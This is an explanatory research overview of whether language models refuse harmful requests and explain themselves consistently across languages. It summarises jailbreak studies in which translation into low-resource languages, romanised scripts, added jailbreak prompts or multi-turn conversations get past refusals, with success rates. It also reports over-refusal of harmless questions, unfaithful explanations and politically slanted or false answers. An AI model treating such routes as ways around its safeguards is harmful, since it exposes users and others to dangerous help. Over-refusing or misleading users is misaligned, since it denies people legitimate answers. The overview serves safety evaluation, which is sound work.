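# Consistency of AI models' self-explanations and safety behaviour across languages

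## What is being compared and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages, though developers train them largely on English text. Developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and the models usually explain their refusals. Cross-lingual consistency is agreement between a model's outputs when it is given the same question or request in two languages. Researchers study it because a model that behaves well in English may not behave well in other languages.

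Suppose one person asks a model in English how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, and another asks the same thing in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but little digital text. In English the model refuses, explaining that burglary is a crime and someone could get hurt. Does it also refuse in Yoruba? Does it give the same reasons? Did those reasons actually produce the refusal in both languages? A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The model could refuse and cite the law in both languages, even though a single alarming word triggered the refusal in Yoruba. A locksmith's innocent question containing that word would then get the same refusal and the same remarks about the law.

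A model that can operate software can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, so "declines" needs a careful definition for such models. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that can call external tools, measures this "say-do gap". Most of the research compares only text.

### Why training leans on English

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training that produce a model's behaviour. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The model learns a great deal about language and facts this way. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by fine-tuning it on selected examples, which for safety are harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback,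 which rewards outputs people prefer and penalises those they do not.

English dominates the first stage partly because it dominates the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish second at 6.0%. Training sets can lean further toward English. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, puts multilingual text at roughly 7% of the pre-training mixture, across 17 languages. The other 93% is not all English prose, since code and mathematics also take a large share. The multilingual data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cover 11 languages, including Hindi but not Yoruba. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the August 2025 announcement of two models with downloadable weights, describes their training set as mostly English.

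Developers publish less about the safety stage. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics venues and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. These counts are only indirect evidence about training data. The survey also covered 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only 5 of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. That count dates from mid-2025, and developers may do this work without reporting it.

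A model trained mostly in English can still behave safely in Hindi. If it has learned that the English and Hindi words for burglary mean the same thing, it could in principle apply its English safety training to a Hindi request. The concern is that a model's abilities may transfer to other languages more fully than its safety training does. Pre-training data contains stray text in other languages, which helps models handle languages their developers never meant to support. For that reason, Yong and colleagues doubt that developers can safely leave such languages out of their tests.

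### Refusals, reasons and faithfulness

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and tooling for training models, and a low-resource language has little. The number of speakers is a poor guide to which category a language belongs in. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages that have over 1.2 billion speakers between them, yet all 12 are low-resource compared with English. The distinction is also a matter of degree, and Hindi has much more text and tooling than Odia.

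A refusal is a response that declines a request, with or without a stated reason. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. The unsafe-response rate, which papers usually call attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. These rates can differ, probably most in the languages the model knows least well. For example, a garbled Yoruba answer to the burglary question raises the compliance rate but not the unsafe-response rate, because a burglar couldn't use it.

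Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A test with only harmful prompts cannot detect it, and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. A quarter of the prompts in IndicSafe are therefore harmless controls. One older model, Mistral-7B, refused 61.6% of these controls in Punjabi.

A self-explanation is the reason a model gives for its answer, either in free text or as evidence quoted from the input. A reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Some researchers count it as a self-explanation too. The trace can be in a different language from the prompt and the answer. For example, a model given a question in Hindi (the prompt language) may write its trace in English (the reasoning language) and then answer in Hindi.

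*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the two usual standards for judging a model's explanation of its answer. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a human reader, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to say whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. With the options in one order, it picks "plausible" and explains that throw-ins are common in football; with the options swapped, it picks "implausible" and explains that midfielders like Silva do not usually take them. Both explanations sound reasonable, at least to someone who does not follow football, but neither mentions the order of the options, which is what changed the answer.

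Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons. Researchers instead alter the input or cut the reasoning trace short, then see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that many of these tests assume language models are stable, when the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs and removing a comma can change a prediction. The problem is more serious when comparing languages, because translation changes the wording of the whole prompt.

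Plausibility is also hard to compare across languages because it depends on the reader. A native Yoruba speaker may find a stilted explanation in Yoruba less convincing than a fluent one in English, even if the two are equally faithful. A model might also give equally convincing explanations in both languages when only one of them is faithful.

### The standard test

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from variations on one experiment, which starts with a list of harmful requests in English, often from an existing benchmark. The list can introduce error, because English speakers writing it may leave out harms that matter to Yoruba speakers and include others that make little sense to them.

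Many studies use only machine translation to put prompts into other languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had native speakers translate them, with instructions to keep the intent of a prompt rather than its literal wording. A bad translation can remove the harmful intent, for example by turning a burglary into a visit, and a helpful answer from the model is then little evidence about its safety.

The researchers send every version to the model under the same settings. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single response may not be typical. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten responses per prompt. Length limits also affect the comparison. IndicSafe caps responses at 200 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so an answer may be cut off before its harmful part or its warning. The cutoff comes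 earlier in the answer when the model breaks a script into more fragments.

Researchers then have the responses graded, either in the original language or after translation into English. Translation lets English-speaking staff check the work, but it may make a garbled answer read clearly or garble a clear one. In either case the grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that receives the response with instructions and returns a label or a score. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) found LLM judges in 23 of the 43 studies it reviewed. A judge may itself be weaker in the languages being tested. Researchers also have to choose the cut-off between safe and unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, for example, have their judge score valid responses from 1 to 5 and count only 4 and 5 as safe.

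The last step is to calculate the rate of unsafe responses in each language. If the judge marks 5 of 100 English responses as unsafe and 12 of 100 Yoruba ones, the rates are 5% and 12%, and the gap is 7 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the model's handling of Yoruba and some from the translation, chance or the judge, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributes. They also don't measure whether the person asking can read the reply. An English refusal is safe but not very useful to someone who reads only Yoruba, so *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of whether models respond in the language of the prompt.

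### Equal rates and item-level agreement

Even with perfect translation and judging, comparing refusal rates between languages can hide differences on individual prompts. Suppose a model is given 100 harmful prompts in both English and Hindi. It refuses 90 in each language, but only 82 prompts are refused in both. The standard test finds no gap because the rates are equal, even though the model refuses 16 of the prompts in one language and not the other.

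| | Refused in Hindi | Not refused in Hindi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Not refused in English | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model refuses 82 prompts in both languages and 2 in neither, so its decision is the same on 84. It refuses the other 16 in only one language. Someone who can ask in both languages can therefore get answers to 18 prompts, compared with 10 for someone who can ask in only one.

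If *p* and *q* are the refusal rates in the two languages and *b* is the share of prompts refused in both, the model behaves the same way in both languages on a share 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*b* of the prompts. The standard test measures *p* and *q* but not *b*. If both refusal rates are 90%, *b* can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so agreement can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

Most of the 84% agreement follows from the high refusal rates. If refusals in Hindi had no connection with those in English, we would still expect the model to refuse 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of prompts in both languages and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% in neither, for an agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

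Random variation between runs could also produce a figure this low. If a model refuses every harmful prompt with a probability of 90% in every language, two runs of the same 100 English prompts would agree on only about 82. Mismatches between English and Hindi would then be due to chance, not language. Running the English prompts twice measures this variation. If the two English runs agree on 97 prompts but the English and Hindi runs agree on only 84, the language or the translation is making a difference.

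Pattnayak and Chowdhuri measured item-level agreement on real models. Their judge labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and the label was the same in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. They describe this as divergence in nearly 90% of cases. That is true of all 12 languages taken together, but it would badly overstate how often any two languages disagree. If each language independently matched a model's usual label 85% of the time, all 12 would match it on only 14% of prompts. The labels also overlap because the judge's instructions allow an appropriate refusal to count as safe, so two equally harmless responses could be counted as a disagreement.

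The comparison between models better shows that a model's share of safe responses can be steady across languages even when its decisions on individual prompts are not. Qwen 1.5 had the steadiest share of the ten models, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across languages, against nearly 12 for LLaMA 4. Yet it scored lower on per-model consistency, evidently a looser measure than 12-way agreement, with 63.8% against LLaMA 4's 79.7%. Qwen's share was steady partly because under 5% of its responses were safe, which left little room for variation.

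### What would count as a consistent model

A consistent model would make the same decision on an item in each language about as reliably as it repeats its decisions within one language, for both harmless and harmful prompts. If it refused the burglary question in Yoruba, it would give the same reasons as in English, and those reasons would do equally well on tests of faithfulness in both languages. A consistent model is not necessarily safe, because one that answered all 100 harmful prompts in both languages would have perfect agreement.

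Explanations can be consistent without being identically worded. A model's phrasing varies even between two runs in English, and more than one explanation of a decision can be valid, as both Agarwal and colleagues and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. If the English refusal of one prompt mentions the law and the Yoruba refusal mentions the danger to the family, that is weak evidence of a difference between the languages, but the same pattern across hundreds of prompts is systematic and worth explaining.

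The decision itself should not always match either. Yong and colleagues cite the word "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem Westernised. A request for banana jokes is innocent in one setting but may not be in another, so a model that treats both requests the same way could be wrong about one of them. Someone who knows both languages has to confirm that the two prompts ask for the same thing before anyone scores a mismatch as an inconsistency.

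## Refusal of translated harmful requests

In October 2023, three research teams reported that chatbots that refused nearly every harmful request in English answered many of the same requests in other languages. Developers have since replaced those models, but the results still matter because later researchers reuse the prompts and compare newer models with the old figures, sometimes wrongly.

### Early results on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

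In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, an English benchmark of 520 harmful instructions, into 12 languages. They sent every version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators then labelled each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear.

GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the prompts in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with about 1% in English. The 79% figure is the result most often quoted, and it describes an attacker who tries all four languages. The rate for a single language averaged 35% and was highest in Zulu, at 53%. The figure equivalent to the 79% was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so the extra attempts do not explain the gap between the groups.

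| Language | Harmful answer (%) | Refusal (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 was also inconsistent across low-resource languages. For 26% of the prompts, it gave no harmful answer in Zulu but gave one in Scottish Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, so testing only Zulu would have missed these failures.

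*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguished between accidental and deliberate bypassing of a model's safety training. An ordinary Swahili speaker might get a dangerous answer just by writing in Swahili, while an attacker might choose Swahili on purpose and add a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to stop the model from refusing.

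Their benchmark, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, again in the June 2023 releases. They sent each prompt both alone, to represent an ordinary user, and with a popular English jailbreak prompt, to represent an attacker. They translated the replies into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to grade them. In a pilot with 15 prompts in 30 languages, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with those of human graders (kappa = 0.86).

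| Unsafe-response rate (%) | ChatGPT, request alone | ChatGPT, with jailbreak prompt | GPT-4, request alone | GPT-4, with jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 72.1 | 1.0 | 28.3 |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3 | 81.9 | 3.6 | 40.2 |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3 | 81.5 | 4.1 | 37.1 |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9 | 79.4 | 10.2 | 44.8 |

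When the request came alone, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. ChatGPT's ratio depends heavily on Bengali, where its rate of unsafe answers was 28%. In Swahili the rate was 8%, the same as in Vietnamese and less than half the 18% in Thai. GPT-4's rates in the low-resource languages were closer together, from 6% in Swahili to 13% in Bengali.

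The jailbreak prompt mattered far more than the language. It raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses in English from under 1% to 72%, and switching to another language added about 9 points on average. With the prompt, the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages disappeared for ChatGPT and shrank for GPT-4.

The request-alone figures probably overstate how often ordinary users received unsafe answers. Most of the prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made by asking people to provoke harmful output, and few everyday questions resemble them. Some could still be sincere. A person in distress might well ask how to hide self-harm, for example, and ChatGPT responded safely to that prompt in English and Chinese but not in Thai or Swahili.

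In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built a larger benchmark, XSafety. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, covering 14 safety issues such as insults, crime and privacy. Professional translators corrected the output of Google Translate, changing 15.5% of it in a first round and 3.4% in a second. The team tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2 and two open models, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna. They also used ChatGPT to judge English translations of the replies.

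All four models had their lowest unsafe-response rate in English. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages, with a high of 37.4% in Bengali. Translation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Thirteen of the 14 prompt sets were originally in Chinese and translated into English, yet ChatGPT's unsafe rate was higher in Chinese (8.1%) than in English.

Errors by the judge explain some of the gap. When human annotators labelled a sample of ChatGPT's replies, the unsafe rate fell from 13.6% to 9.3% in Hindi and rose from 2.0% to 2.3% in English, which narrowed the gap from 11.6 points to 7.0. Human annotation did not reduce every gap, and it slightly raised LLaMA-2's average unsafe rate.

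XSafety measures more than refusal. One of its 14 sets, the one on which ChatGPT did worst, contains multiple-choice questions about physical safety, such as whether to keep warm with a blanket or with antifreeze. A model can get these wrong because it lacks the knowledge in the language of the question, even if it would refuse every request for help with a crime.

In their later survey, Yong and colleagues used the XSafety results to argue against ranking models by their average across languages. ChatGPT was safer than PaLM-2 on average, but 37.4% of its responses were unsafe in Bengali, its worst language, compared with 29.9% for PaLM-2 in Japanese, its worst, so the average would have misled a Bengali speaker choosing between the two.

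### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat the translation test on models from 2024 and early 2025, with very different results. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench into 17 other languages, much as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) did for its PolyRefuse dataset. They sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data exists, from English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba and Zulu in Tier 4.

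With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. It refused none in Yoruba. Qwen failed to refuse 75% in Yoruba and 96% in Swahili. On average in Tier 4, Qwen failed to refuse about 55% and Aya about 35%.

These are compliance rates, not unsafe-response rates, because Ifebi and colleagues count every reply that their LLM judge does not label as a refusal. They exclude incoherent replies, but their filter only checks features such as length, valid characters and whether the text is in the expected language, so a fluent reply that misses the point of the request would pass. Compliance and unsafe-response rates can differ widely. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 5% of the prompts, for a compliance rate of 95%, but gave harmful answers to just 29%.

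The researchers also report a sharp drop in safety between Tiers 2 and 3. The share of combinations of language and rewriting method in which the model mostly refused fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen. Each of these tiers has only 16 combinations (four languages and four rewriting methods), so a fall from 75% to 31% means 12 combinations became 5. Swahili, an outlier in Tier 3, could account for more than half of that fall. In Hindi, also in Tier 3, Llama's compliance rate was only 15% with plain translation. The amount of training data is evidently a rough guide to a model's behaviour in a particular language.

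The Tier 4 figures for Aya are inconsistent. Its average compliance rate with plain translation was about 35%, yet the paper reports that Aya mostly complied in 95% of the Tier 4 combinations. The results for Llama and Qwen are therefore better evidence of a large gap.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. They translated the MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu with Google Translate, kept the 47 best translations and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili).

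Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer bypasses the safeguards of commercial models. They contrast their results with a harmful-response rate of 83.49% for Swahili in the 2023 MultiJail study, but that rate is for ChatGPT with an added jailbreak prompt. With translation alone, the condition Marx and Dunaiski repeated, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.94%, so their results do not show an improvement in that language.

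The Zulu results give more reason to think that models have improved. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the Zulu prompts in 2023, while six of the seven newer models did so for at most 10%. However, the two studies used different prompts, and some developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in MultiJail. Because of this possibility, Wang and colleagues avoided Anthropic's collection, the source of most of MultiJail.

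The 47 prompts are also too few to rule out a smaller gap. Marx and Dunaiski found no statistically significant link between language and harmful answers (*p* = 0.089), but all seven models gave harmful answers least often in English, which looks more like a small effect than no effect. DeepSeek's rates in Zulu and Swahili differ by only about two prompts.

The two studies are compatible because small open models may have much weaker safety training than commercial ones, and commercial services can add filters outside the model. The studies also differ in their prompts, languages and grading. Neither included a model from late 2025 or 2026, so their figures may not hold for current models.

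### The systematic review and 12 South Asian languages

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records in three databases. They conclude that safety remains much weaker in low-resource languages. The review describes the studies but does not combine their numbers, so it does not estimate how large the gap is now or whether it is shrinking. The first evidence it cites on translated requests is the 79% figure for GPT-4, but it omits that this figure combines four languages.

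For South Asia, Lemofouet and colleagues draw on two benchmarks by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, IndicSafe and *IndicJR* (2026), both covering 12 languages. IndicJR uses 45,000 prompts to test whether jailbreaks work on 12 families of models. According to the review, models tested on IndicJR were consistently less safe in languages with less text and tooling.

IndicJR also shows that a test's format can change its result. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested models once with replies required in JSON, a structured data format, and once with free-form replies. Models refused more often in the JSON version, but it did not prevent jailbreaks. A developer who relied on the JSON version would have overestimated the model's safety.

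The benchmark includes prompts in native scripts, in Latin letters and in a mixture of the two, because many people in South Asia type their languages in Latin letters. Testing only in the native script can miss large failures. In Minionese, Llama failed to refuse 15% of the harmful prompts in standard Hindi but 99% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Mixing languages within a prompt, which is also common in multilingual communities, can weaken refusals too.

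Lemofouet and colleagues found far fewer safety benchmarks for African languages. One of them, LSR, measures the loss of refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. One study in their review found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. Testing with harmful requests translated from English is unlikely to uncover this problem, because the dangerous answers are responses to harmless questions.

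### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers

Yong, Menghini and Bach found several kinds of unclear reply from GPT-4. It sometimes repeated phrases or produced nonsense. When asked for a script to hack a computer, it sometimes took "script" to mean a play. It also often just named the prompt's language or translated the prompt into English.

Unclear replies can make a model look safer in the languages it handles worst. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 29% of the prompts in Hmong and 53% in Zulu, but two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. Of the clear replies, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. If GPT-4 had understood Hmong better without learning to refuse in it, it might have given more harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu.

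Deng and colleagues found the same problem in open models. LLaMA-2-Chat gave unsafe answers to only 2.8% of the non-English prompts, but 22% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English prompts and 23% of the Bengali ones, but three-quarters of its Bengali replies were invalid and under 2% were safe.

Newer models still have this weakness. Marx and Dunaiski found a clear link between language and the type of reply when they counted irrelevant replies as a separate type, but the link was no longer significant when they compared harmful replies with all the others. Their single-prompt test therefore gave clearer evidence that language affects whether a reply makes sense than that it affects whether a reply is harmful. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite evidence that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources.

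### Possible causes of a failure

Unsafe-response rates do not show why a model answers a Zulu prompt that it refuses in English. Translation errors aside, the model's safety training may not have carried over to Zulu, or the model may have understood the topic but not the harmful intent. In a commercial service, a separate filter may have caught the English prompt and missed the Zulu one. A developer would need to fix each of these problems differently.

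Yong, Menghini and Bach acknowledge that their experiment does not explain why translation gets round GPT-4's safeguards. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so they could not tell how the model had learned Zulu or how much of its safety training was in other languages. They also did not determine whether the unclear replies came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weakness in the language.

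Marx and Dunaiski's second experiment used 55 conversations in which an attacker leads the model to a harmful answer over several turns. With machine-translated prompts, the harmful-response rate across models averaged 73% in English and 69% in Afrikaans, but only 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. When native speakers improved the opening prompts and carried on the conversations themselves, the rates in Zulu and Xhosa rose by 12 to 13 points. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had lowered these rates.

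Yet the rate also rose in English, by 15 points, where no translation was involved. The native speakers spoke to only three of the seven models and could adapt to the replies, whereas the automated test sent a fixed series of prompts. Better tactics or the choice of models could therefore explain the whole increase in Zulu and Xhosa. Poor translation may also have contributed, since the automated test produced more gibberish in those two languages, but its effect cannot be isolated from this comparison.

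### Refusals of harmless requests

Some models refuse harmless questions more often in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, tests four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. It counts a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no useful information. GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2.0%) in Zulu. These numbers are small, but they make up nearly all of its refusals across the nine languages.

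The newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the questions overall, or about two in 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Recent commercial models thus seem to rarely refuse ordinary medical questions outright, at least in these languages. The test does not rule out vaguer or less accurate answers in Zulu, and according to the benchmark paper, differences in refusals may come from company policies as well as from the models.

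Most medical questions do not look dangerous, so they are an easy test of over-refusal. A locksmith's question about opening a locked door is harder, because it resembles a burglar's. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, a benchmark of 8,400 seemingly toxic but harmless prompts in seven languages. Ifebi and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt in Minionese, but their attack success rates cover only the harmful prompts, so they do not measure over-refusal.

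### Political questions

Developers may also train models to avoid political topics. For example, Chinese regulations require generative AI providers to prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five from elsewhere refused less than 3% of the time.

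Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. Chinese models still refused more often than American ones when the user switched to English. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause but note that their comparison does not prove it.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares languages more directly. Of eight models that answered sensitive political questions factually in English, six refused or gave slanted answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. Such results need enough questions, because an apparent effect of 88 percentage points in one model, Kimi-K2, fell to 9 points when the researchers increased the number of questions from 8 to 32.

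*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked DeepSeek from July to September 2025 and found refusal rates of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but the refused topics differed. DeepSeek refused English prompts more often when they were about freedom of speech or liberalism in China, and Chinese prompts more often when they were about topics such as suffering under communist rule.

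The pattern extends beyond Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic. The Russian models may refuse more in Russian because of their domestic audience, but this does not explain the Arabic results for the Chinese and French models.

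Models can also avoid a political question without refusing to answer it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that evasion shifted from refusal toward deflection in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift in nine models that process both images and text. All nine were more likely to adopt the Chinese state's framing when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Several refused more often in English, and the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese.

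A user may notice a refusal and look elsewhere, but a false answer is harder to spot. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model's answer described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

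## Separating language effects from prompt and translation effects

A gap in unsafe-response rates between two languages can come from the model, the language, the prompts or their translation, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University estimated these effects separately in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

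### How item response theory works

A pupil's score on a school test depends on their ability and the difficulty of the questions. An average score can't distinguish a strong class taking a hard test from a weak class taking an easy one. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together, from the record of who got which question right. It can also identify unfair questions. If pupils who take a maths test in Bengali do as well as those who take it in English on every question except the seventh, the problem is probably in the Bengali version of that question.

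Zhang and colleagues treat models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and safe responses as the right answers. The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability.

| Symbol | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language |
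| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely |
| γ | Language | Difficulty the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | Prompt and language | Difficulty the language adds to this prompt in particular |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. Suppose a Bengali prompt has α = 1, θ + δ = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.2. If τ = 0, the expression inside σ is 1 − (−1 + 0.2) = 1.8, and the chance of a safe response is 0.86. If τ = 1.5, the expression is 0.3 and the chance is 0.57. The higher τ triples the risk of an unsafe response to this prompt, from 14% to 43%, although the model is no less safe in Bengali generally.

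The responses alone can't separate γ from τ. If every prompt were harder in Bengali by the same amount, a γ of 0.5 would fit the data as well as a τ of 0.5 for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held τ close to zero for those. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small and a few are large.

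In simulated data, this selection worked well when some prompts were harder in translation and others easier. But when half were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts had a gap of their own, which is worse than choosing at random. The estimates of τ are therefore trustworthy only if the gaps don't nearly all run in one direction. In the real data, 59% of the gaps were positive, though that figure comes from the same method.

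### Data and fit

The study covers 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, many of them smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues ran most of them at four sampling settings, which differ mainly in temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words), giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

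A single θ per model is a reasonable simplification, because models that were safer on one type of harm tended to be safer on others. The fitted model also predicts unseen responses well. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it gave the safe one the higher probability of being safe 94% of the time. A simple table of how often each prompt gets a safe response in each language scored 89%. When the researchers left out all of one developer's models, the table did slightly better than the fitted model (86% against 83%). The method is therefore more useful for separating causes than for prediction.

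Separating language effects from prompt and translation effects changes how models compare. When Zhang and colleagues ranked configurations by θ instead of by unsafe-response rate, 43% of them moved at least ten places.

### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. On average, Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. This is the opposite of what Deng and colleagues found with the same prompts in 2023, and it conflicts with the conclusion of Lemofouet and colleagues' review.

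The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. A model's unsafe-response rate varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across sampling settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models, and four of those were Grok models. English was the least safe for 2 of the other 12, and we would expect one or two if all ten languages were equally likely to come last. So outside Grok there is little sign that English is especially unsafe, or that it is especially safe, as the earlier view would predict.

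The reversal was largest when Grok answered without a reasoning trace, with unsafe-response rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

The age of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the reversal. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained models on its prompts, but that would probably have improved safety most in English. More plausibly, the prompts might work best in English because English speakers wrote them. However, Zhang and colleagues also found the reversal on XSafety, most of which was translated from Chinese. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested on XSafety in 2023 were safest in English, so the models themselves have probably changed.

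Zhang and colleagues don't know why Grok is less safe in English, though they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Grok 4.3, a newer model, may not have this problem. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark in four languages, gave it a safety score of 0.72 out of 1 both in English and across all four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

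### Results from Korean, Spanish and open models

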